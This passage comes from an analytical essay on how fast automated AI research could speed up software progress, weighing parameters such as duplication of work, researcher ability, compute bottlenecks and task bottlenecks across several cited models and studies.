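The model in Forethought's paper on the speed of a software intelligence explosion, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, shows how much the distinction matters. It combines the idea production function with the previous section's formula for research input, R:

improvement in software per year ∝ A^φ · R^λ

R = labour^α · computing power^(1−α)

A is again the quality of software. Forethought's central values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α (labour's share) and 0.75 for φ. If computing power stays the same, multiplying the number of equally able researchers by n multiplies the pace of progress by n^(αλ), which is n^0.3 with these values.

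Forethought imagines an AI system that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The extra researchers make software progress 30^0.3, or 2.8, times as fast. Faster thinking has a larger effect, 30^0.5 or 5.5 times, because Forethought applies λ only to researchers working in parallel, and a person who thinks faster does not duplicate their own work. Together the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

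Suppose a company instead hired 30 times as many people from a pool whose ability follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 4. Their average ability would fall by 57%, so effective labour would rise only 12.8-fold. If the true duplication value, λ, were 0.8, progress would speed up by a factor of 12.8^(0.5 × 0.8), which is also 2.8. Someone who counted researchers and assumed equal ability would conclude that λ was 0.6. But 30 copies would speed up progress by a factor of 3.9, because their average ability would not fall.

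More generally, when a workforce expands within a fixed pool that has a Pareto index of a, counting heads gives

measured λ = true λ × (1 − 1/a)

The table shows what a measured value of 0.6 would mean for different pools.

| Pareto index of the human pool | True λ | Speed-up from 30 times as many copies | Speed-up including faster thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fall in ability | 0.6 | 2.8 | 15 |
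| 5 | 0.75 | 3.6 | 20 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.9 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 25 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 30 |

An index of 2 would require a λ of 1.2, which would mean that researchers working in parallel make one another more productive. If AI researchers' ability is that unequal, either companies are sorting people imperfectly or counting researchers would give a figure other than 0.6.

These differences are moderate compared with the other uncertainties. Forethought's simulation draws the initial speed-up from a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, rather than using the 15-fold figure directly, partly because surveys of AI researchers and other methods gave very different answers. Forethought finds a 57% chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would then happen within one year, and an 18% chance that at least ten years of progress would. Doubling the initial speed-up makes the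 simulated process run twice as fast, so raising it from 15 to 21 would shorten the process by about 30%.

Changing λ in Forethought's simulation does not affect whether progress accelerates, because Forethought chooses the returns to software research, r, separately. Each doubling of software takes 2^(αλ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. At an r of 1.2, raising λ from 0.6 to 0.8 makes each doubling 4.5% shorter than the last, instead of 3.4%. If falling ability had also biased the estimate of r by the same proportion, the true r would be 1.6 and each doubling would be 10% shorter than the last. A correction that large seems unlikely for a field that has grown as fast as AI.

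### Where the value of 0.6 comes from

Forethought defines λ, the diminishing returns to parallel work, by asking how much faster software would improve if labour doubled instantly. It compares the problem to the fact that nine women can't have a baby in one month. By this definition, λ should include the effects of duplicated work and of steps that have to happen in order, but not a fall in researchers' average ability.

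The 0.6 is a judgement. Forethought's note on it refers to an older model of AI takeoff, which used 0.7. Neither value is a statistical estimate, so nobody could correct them by adding data on researchers' ability. Anyone who picks such a number has to draw on experience of human teams, and large human teams may achieve less per person partly because their later recruits are weaker. The 0.6 could therefore include some effect of falling ability, even though its definition excludes that, and nobody can say how much.

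One way to judge such values of λ is to ask how fast a single researcher would have to work to match a thousand. The answer is 1000^λ times normal speed, which is 16 times if λ is 0.4, 63 times if it is 0.6 and 251 times if it is 0.8. This question is easier to answer for copies than for people, because for people the answer also depends on whether the single researcher is as good as the best of the thousand or only as good as the average.

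Large changes in λ had a limited effect on the older model's forecasts. According to *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed its forecast by two to five years, depending on the other settings. A correction for ability would be much smaller and in the opposite direction.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one researcher could duplicate more work than the same number of people, who think differently from one another. The right λ for copies might be below 0.6, even if human experience exaggerates diminishing returns by including weaker recruits. With a λ of 0.4, 30 times as many copies would only double the pace of progress.

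A reader's comment on *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* described how copies could end up duplicating each other's work. If copies divided up a literature search by each taking one page of results and following the references that interested them, their shared interests would soon lead them to the same papers. They would also share the original's blind spots, so a billion Einsteins might all ignore quantum physics.

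Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, makes a similar point in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, and he regards the similarity of today's AI copies as a severe limitation.

Suppose a good idea looks so unpromising that each researcher has only a 2% chance of trying it. If 100 people decide independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one will try it. If 100 copies all make the same decision, the chance is still 2%. The copies are just as able as the people, but adding more of them doesn't raise the chance that one of them tries the idea.

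Shared errors also limit what copies gain by pooling their judgement. Suppose that n researchers rate research proposals, that their errors are equally large, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their ratings is then as accurate as the average from this many independent researchers:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

If the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1, a thousand copies are about as accurate as ten independent researchers, and no number of copies can be more accurate than those ten.

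Real copies would behave differently from one another, because they can start from different instructions, read different papers and make different random choices. A company can also assign each copy a separate topic. These differences and assignments prevent much of the simplest duplication, but the copies may still share a mistaken view about which topics are worth assigning. Trammell expects companies will eventually be able to make AI teams more diverse than human teams, because an artificial neural network is easier to alter than a brain.

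Copies also have advantages that could raise λ above the human value. A new copy can start with everything an existing one knows, whereas a new employee may need years of education and months to learn a project. Copies can share code and experimental records directly. Trammell adds that copies, unlike human researchers, presumably will not leave to found rival companies. He expects a large one-time improvement in coordination when AI researchers replace human ones.

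λ could therefore be higher or lower for copies than for people. Copying removes the composition effect, which is a reason to raise a value estimated from human headcounts, but shared errors could easily cancel that increase.

### A ceiling on parallel research

A constant λ implies that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress, however inefficiently. Trammell thinks this is implausible and gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds, so no number of engineers could do it in ten minutes.

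He proposes that there is a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at one time. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelisation technology, which includes tools for dividing work, coordinating researchers and combining their results. Software that manages a team of AI agents is one example. Effective research input is the smaller of the available research effort and the ceiling.

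Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back human research more than the ceiling has. If so, we can learn little from past data about where the ceiling is or how fast it could rise. AI researchers could end the shortage quickly, and the outcome would then depend on which of three cases applies.

If the ceiling rises at least as fast as research effort, it has no effect, and the usual models correctly predict whether progress accelerates. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology advances, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it keep accelerating.

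The toy example from the previous section can illustrate all three outcomes. Each doubling of software doubles the number of AI researchers and takes 1.5 times as many papers as the previous doubling. Suppose the field can use only one researcher at first, and this limit rises by a fixed factor with each doubling.

| Doubling of software | Months if the ceiling doubles each time | Months if it rises 1.7-fold | Months if it rises 1.5-fold |
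|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Third | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2 |

In the last column, the field has eight AI researchers by the fourth doubling but can use fewer than four of them. If the ceiling did not rise at all, each doubling would take 50% longer than the one before.

In Trammell's model, evidence that AI software has improved faster than research inputs have grown no longer implies that progress will accelerate on fixed hardware. Whether it does depends on the ceiling. But if software has improved more slowly than inputs have grown, progress on fixed hardware will not accelerate in this model either.

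Trammell gives two reasons for a ceiling in AI research. The first is that a million researchers are useful only if they can coordinate, by making plans that do not overlap and learning from one another's results. The second is that some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but they do not shorten this sequence unless they are also faster.

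Training has a similar effect, because AI researchers cannot benefit from a better model until someone has trained it. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that a neglected but pivotal influence on growth is how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, from better AI to better research and back to better AI. It also finds that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, although growth can be faster than exponential without this happening.

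Forethought's earlier simulation also had a version that accounted for training time. In that version, training has to become twice as fast whenever the pace of software progress doubles, so researchers use some of their improvements to shorten training. If software would otherwise have to double five times before the pace doubled, it now has to double six times. This barely changed the chance of compressing three years of progress into one year. But the simulation assumes that researchers can always trade better software for shorter training, which is the kind of assumption Trammell questions.

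Trammell suggests measuring the limits directly by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers would measure how much progress each group made in a fixed period and look for the point at which extra agents mostly duplicated work or got in one another's way. They could then test how far better coordination tools moved that point.

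An important advantage of this design over human data is that all the agents would be equally able, so the results could not include a composition effect. The experiment would still have to separate duplication from ideas getting harder to find, as Trammell acknowledges, because a larger group also gets further and so faces harder problems.

Comparing how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result could solve this. Suppose that each agent has the same amount of computing power for experiments, and that 100 agents take one hour to reach a result that takes 10 agents four hours. Ten times as many agents are four times as fast, so λ is about 0.6. If the smaller group needed 6.3 hours, λ would be 0.8, and if it needed ten hours, there would be no duplication. Both groups make the same improvements, so the difficulty of finding them does not affect the comparison.

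Even a clear result might not apply to all AI research. NanoGPT is small and quick to train, so agents can test many ideas with little compute. Everyone also agrees on what counts as progress. Large experiments take longer, and researchers often disagree about which problem to work on.

### Computing power as a second limit

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. With 30 times as many researchers and the same number of chips, each could run only a thirtieth as many experiments of a given size. Copies run on chips too, so a company that runs more copies has fewer chips left for experiments. It can avoid this trade-off by buying more chips or making its software more efficient.

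How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers might choose better experiments or learn the same thing from smaller ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs uses 0.5% more computing power per researcher when the elasticity is 0.5, 1% more when it is 1, and 2% more when it is 2.

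Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the threshold for an intelligence explosion depends on this elasticity. The table gives their condition for each case and the speed-up from having 30 times as many equally able researchers with the same computing power. The table assumes that labour and computing power have equal weight in research.

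| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up if λ = 0.6 | Speed-up if λ = 0.8 | Speed-up if λ = 1 | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 10.5 | φ + λ > 1 |
| 1 (Forethought's assumption) | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 | φ + αλ > 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | φ > 1 |

The condition for an elasticity of 2 applies to any elasticity above 1, and the one for 0.5 to any below 1. With Forethought's φ of 0.75, the first two conditions hold for every λ in the table. The third requires a φ above 1, so it fails whatever the value of λ. Removing the effect of falling ability from λ would then make research slightly faster but could not produce an explosion. With an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of copies would at most double research input. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, since a constant number of human researchers could then produce explosive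 growth without any automation.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could examine how the companies changed the amount of computing power used per employee.

They got two contradictory answers. When they used raw computing power as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour could easily replace computing power. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its leading models, the elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is compatible with zero, which would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing unless the number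 of large experiments also grows.

The two answers differ because leading models grew so quickly. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using 100 times as much of it per employee. That implies an elasticity of 2, which is a very strong response. But if a large experiment also needs 100 times as much computing power as before, it now costs ten times as much relative to wages. Companies still run the same number of these experiments per employee despite the higher price, so the elasticity is zero.

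Each estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu note that if raw computing power were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the result, but it does. The second estimate relies on poorer data because they had no yearly figures for the computing power used in research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments the same at every company in every year, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

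The first estimate is also less stable than its standard error suggests. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards. When they calculated the price of computing power differently, it fell to 0.89, which is slightly below the threshold of 1 and compatible with Forethought's assumption. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in all their checks.

Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as equally able, so a change in ability could bias their results. If average ability falls while computing power gets cheaper, headcount overstates the growth of labour, and the average wage understates the rise in the price of a unit of ability. These errors cancel out if the true elasticity is 1, but make the estimate too high if it is above 1. For example, if ability had halved while wages rose tenfold relative to the price of computing power, an estimate of 2.58 would mean a true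 elasticity of about 2.2. This correction is far too small to explain the gap between their two estimates.

The elasticity therefore matters more than the composition effect for forecasts of what copies can achieve. Raising the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 in the table multiplies the speed-up by three to five, whereas raising λ from 0.6 to 0.8 multiplies it by at most 1.6.

### Feedback between different kinds of research

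Holding hardware fixed is useful for studying software alone, but a company whose AI becomes more valuable can buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback in their models, along with possible shortages of human labour, computing power and data. They estimate that AI progress would accelerate without any growth in outside inputs if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The index measures AI capabilities by combining the results of many tests.

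Their rough estimate of the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and they think it has been rising. The estimate comes from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it mostly describes people working with AI. It does not cover thousands of copies working without people, where duplication and the lack of a composition effect would both matter more.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several kinds of research that speed one another up. Better software can speed up research on chips, for example, and better chips can then speed up research on software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

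In a simple simulation matched to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research led to infinite growth within six years. Shortages in individual tasks did not prevent this as long as AI took over tasks quickly enough. A field that would not grow explosively by itself can therefore still contribute to explosive growth through its effects on other fields.

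Davidson and colleagues treat automation as AI taking over research tasks, rather than as a workforce hiring people of varying ability. This suits the fully automated part of research, but in their simulation people still do 95% of the work outside software, and hiring more researchers there could still lower their average ability.

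## How the quality of AI researchers changes the result

Copies of an AI researcher are as able as the original, so forecasts depend on how good the copied system is as well as how many copies a company can run. Forethought's example of replacing each person with 30 copies assumed that the copies were no better than those people. If a company could copy a system as good as its best researcher, progress would be faster still.

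In the idea production function, effective research labour is q · L, so doubling every researcher's ability has the same effect as doubling their number. With Forethought's central values, either change would make software progress 2^0.3, or 1.23, times as fast. But this may understate the effect of ability. Forethought does not apply λ to faster thinking, and there may be no more reason to apply it to better thinking. If ability works like speed, doubling it would make progress 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as fast.

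### A survey of AI company researchers

For *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher than if everyone were as good as its median researcher. Eight people answered, and their median estimate was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before seeing the answers.

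A real company has a mix of abilities, so replacing its staff with top researchers should help less than this. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real staff is halfway, by ratio, between the two imaginary ones. That splits the 6.25-fold difference into two equal steps, with a real staff 2.5 times as fast as an all-median one and an all-best staff 2.5 times as fast as a real one. The figure for replacing a real staff with the best researchers is their own adjustment, not a survey answer, and they gave it a 90% range of 1.25 to 5.

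They used it to forecast the effect of AI researchers who match the best person, work 30 times as fast and are 30 times as numerous. Speed contributes a factor of 7, numbers a factor of 3 and ability a factor of 2.5. A deduction for the copies' lack of diversity roughly halves the product, to 26. A separate survey about faster and more numerous copies gave 24. Both results include the same factor of 2.5 for ability, so they are not fully independent. Without it, both would be about 10.

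Eight friends' answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence, and nobody has worked at a company where everyone is as good as the best researcher.

### Converting ability into copies

Forethought's model converts a gain in ability into an equivalent increase in the number of copies. In Davidson's illustrative example, making every researcher one standard deviation more able speeds up research 1.5-fold, and so does tripling the number of researchers. One standard deviation of ability is therefore equivalent to tripling the number of copies. The model assumes that each further standard deviation has the same proportional effect, even beyond the human range, so a gain of four standard deviations is equivalent to having 81 times as many copies and makes research about five times as fast.

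Davidson doubts that this is literally true. Perhaps no number of average people could match a genius, and extra copies would eventually stop helping. He hopes these two errors roughly cancel, because most of the "copies" in the later stages of the model stand for higher ability.

The number of copies needed to match a given gain in ability also depends on λ. The table shows by what factor a company would need to increase its number of equally able researchers to match the speed-ups from the AI 2027 survey, assuming labour's share of research input is one-half.

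| λ | Numbers needed to match a 2.5-fold speed-up | Numbers needed to match a 6.25-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98 times | 9,500 times |
| 0.6 | 21 times | 450 times |
| 0.8 | 10 times | 98 times |
| 1 | 6 times | 39 times |

When copies duplicate more of each other's work, it takes more of them to match a given improvement in ability. If falling human ability has made λ look lower than it is, forecasters will therefore overestimate how many copies are needed to match that improvement.

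Davidson also checked his assumptions against the survey. His median settings implied that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research 4 times as fast by raising ability. Combining the survey with an estimate of how much training separates weaker from stronger human experts gave a speedup of only 1.5 times. That calculation used the figure of 2.5, for replacing a real staff. But copies of an AI system all have the same ability, so improving the system is like replacing an all-median staff with an all-best one. Using the figure for that change, 6.25, raised the speedup to 2.2 times.

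With Davidson's illustrative numbers, a 4-fold speed-up has the same effect as multiplying the number of copies by 43, and a 2.2-fold speed-up has the same effect as multiplying it by about 8. He concluded that he might have given ability too much weight, but he also distrusted the lower figure because it implied that doubling the number of copies would help more than doubling effective training compute.

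This conversion doubled the estimate of r in Forethought's forecast from 1.4 to 2.8. If higher ability had no effect and the other adjustments changed r by the same proportions, Forethought's median r would fall from 1.2 to 0.6, and the chance that r exceeds 1 would fall from 58% to 27%.

### A company with only a week

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, and Eli Lifland approached the same question by imagining three companies with the same total computing power.

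| | Slow company | Ordinary company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | All median | A normal mix | All world-class |
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |

The automated company represents 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person. If the slow company would achieve far less than the ordinary one, the same reasoning suggests that the automated company would achieve far more, unless extra labour stops being useful at roughly the level that companies happen to have now. Greenblatt guessed that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow company's total progress. His best guess was that the automated company would make progress about 20 times as fast as the ordinary one.

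The comparison changes time, numbers and ability at once, so we can learn little from it about the effect of ability alone. We can separate the three effects using Forethought's central values and the survey's factor of 2.5.

| Source of the difference | Slow to ordinary | Ordinary to automated |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | 7.1 times | 7.1 times |
| Number of researchers | 1.6 times | 3.2 times |
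| Ability | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| All three | 29 times | 57 times |

Working time matters most on these assumptions, and Greenblatt's guesses are more cautious than the totals.

Critics objected that the slow company is too strange to guide intuition. It would have 625,000 advanced AI chips per researcher for a single week, which is too short for today's largest training runs. Companies have developed their methods for the current balance of people and chips, so the slow company would struggle with a sudden change. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more of its experiments and would do better, but it is hard to guess by how much. One reply is that the current balance is probably not special, because AI researchers have coped with a more than ten-million-fold increase in computing power since 2012, although that increase was gradual.

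### Agents that can do only some of the work

An AI system that is less able than the average researcher lowers the average ability of the combined workforce, as a weaker human recruit would. If 1,000 people of ability 1 work with 10,000 AI copies of ability 0.4, effective labour rises from 1,000 to 5,000, but average ability falls from 1 to about 0.45.

But a single number for ability is a poor description of a system that is excellent at some tasks and useless at others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare improving an algorithm to picking apples. People can reach the whole tree but pick slowly, while AI agents pick the lower branches quickly and can't reach the rest. The share of apples left on the tree is

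share left = h · e^(−bx − cy) + (1 − h) · e^(−bx)

Here h is the share of apples that agents can reach, x is spending on people, and y is spending on agents. The rate at which people find the apples they can reach, per dollar spent, is b, and c is the same rate for agents.

Suppose agents can reach half of the apples, and a dollar spent on agents finds those apples ten times as fast as a dollar spent on people (b is 0.1 and c is 1 per million dollars).

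| Total spending | Apples left, people only | Apples left, agents only | Apples left, agents first and then people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 90% | 68% | 68% |
| $2.2 million | 80% | 56% | 56% |
| $6.9 million | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| $20 million | 14% | 50% | 9% |

The best plan is to spend the first $2.2 million on agents and the rest on people. The first $2.2 million pays for agents who pick 44% of the apples. With another $2.2 million, agents would pick only another 5% of the apples, while people would pick 11%. Two agents can therefore be worth less than two people even if one agent is worth more than one person.

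In this model, each better AI system raises h, which produces a single jump. People then improve the algorithm at the same proportional rate as before, whereas in most models of automated research, better AI makes progress permanently faster. If better systems are released often, the overall trend could still look smooth.

METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, applied this idea to a public competition to train the small language model NanoGPT as fast as possible. It measured the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. This budget is $6.9 million in the example above, but for NanoGPT it was between zero and $3,000, depending on the agent. METR estimated from interviews with two leading contributors that people need about 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1% improvement, so $3,000 of human work buys about 1.2%.

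GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, but the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did. Companies have since released stronger models, whose horizons may be longer. METR tested agents working alone, and people working with agents might achieve more than either would alone.

### Tasks that hold up the rest

Many research tasks recur in every project instead of being used up once someone does them. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models research as a set of such tasks, all of which are necessary. A parameter θ (theta) describes how much the slowest tasks hold back the others. When θ is −1, progress depends on the harmonic mean of output across tasks. If two equally important tasks both start with an output of 1 and one becomes infinitely productive, the harmonic mean rises only to 2.

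Suppose that machines, including AI, do half of all research tasks and account for a third of research spending. Let m be the factor by which their productivity rises, and u the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do. With θ at −1 and a fixed budget, Jones's formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / [(2 − u) / (3√m) + 2u/3]²

If AI takes over half of the human tasks and machines become ten times as productive, u is 0.5 and m is 10. The terms in the square brackets are then 0.16 and 0.33, and progress becomes 4.1 times as fast.

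| Human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machine productivity is unchanged | Speed-up if it rises tenfold | Speed-up if it is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |

In this example, AI cannot speed up research tenfold unless it takes over more than half of the human tasks, no matter how well it does the ones it already handles. A system that is fairly good at nearly every task can therefore speed up research more than one that is excellent at only half of them.

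The result depends on θ. Jones cites a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields that found a typical value of about −1, but the study compared people working in teams, not people working with machines. He expects superintelligent AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design far more than drug development, because experiments make up much less of the work in those two fields.

### Rising output per person without faster progress

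Companies may replace their least able researchers first, since AI can match them soonest. This would raise the average ability of the remaining human researchers, the reverse of the composition effect.

Suppose 1,000 researchers supply 1,000 units of effective labour, and their ability follows a Pareto distribution with an index of 2. AI then replaces the 500 least able and does exactly the work they did. The remaining 500 have an average ability of 1.41, so they supply 707 units and AI supplies 293. The total is still 1,000 units and progress is no faster, but average human output has risen by 41%, and total output per person, including AI's work, has doubled.

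More generally, replacing the least able fraction d multiplies the average person's own output by (1 − d)^(−1/a), where a is the tail index. It multiplies total output per person by 1/(1 − d).

| Least able researchers replaced | Own output per remaining person, index 2 | Own output per remaining person, index 3 | Total output per remaining person | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +15% | +10% | +33% | No change |
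| 50% | +41% | +26% | +100% | No change |
| 75% | +100% | +59% | +300% | No change |

A company could easily mistake these gains for evidence that AI had made its researchers more productive. In the second and third columns, it could avoid this mistake by comparing the same people's output before and after, because nobody in the example produces more than they used to.

Staff surveys have the same problem if they include only the people who remain. METR cites surveys in which people reported that AI made them about two to four times as productive, and advises caution about both figures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that companies track staff surveys, researcher numbers and capital's share of spending, among other measures, because none is reliable alone. These three measures still would not show whether the people who left were less able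 than those who stayed.

### How good AI researchers are

The strongest results come from problems where a computer can score each attempt. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For up to 48 hours, the agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on the results.

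For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, so a team needed about $130 to overtake the people, not counting the computing power for training. Each person earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours.

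The contest was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. But making many attempts is an advantage when each test takes few resources, because many mediocre ideas can then replace a very good one. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of beating the best human idea, 150 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

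Human guidance did not seem to help either. Agents that started from a person's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on tests of the ten faults, while the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%.

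Many research projects are too expensive to try 150 times, or have results that nobody can score automatically, so researchers have to judge in advance which ones are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this ability in AI models with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. In 60% of pairs, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that an experienced researcher had preferred. The other models did not score significantly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the original researcher's choice 77% of the time.

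Suppose the better project in each pair is worth 3 units and the other is worth 1. Choosing at random yields 2 units on average, choosing correctly 60% of the time yields 2.2, and choosing correctly 77% of the time yields about 2.5.

The human advantage is less certain than these figures suggest, because the benchmark measures agreement with people, not whether the projects succeeded. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. The 77% figure applies to pairs that Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher was confident of a clear difference. A reader who commented on the online announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

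Models have done better at predicting measurable results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts.

Poor judgement about projects would greatly reduce what an otherwise excellent AI researcher is worth. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey, choosing better experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25 out of the 6.25-fold difference between an all-best and an all-median staff, which leaves a factor of 1.9 for everything else. With a λ of 0.6, a system that chose experiments as well as the median researcher and matched the best at everything else would be worth about 9 median-level copies, compared with 450 for a system that also matched the best at choosing experiments.
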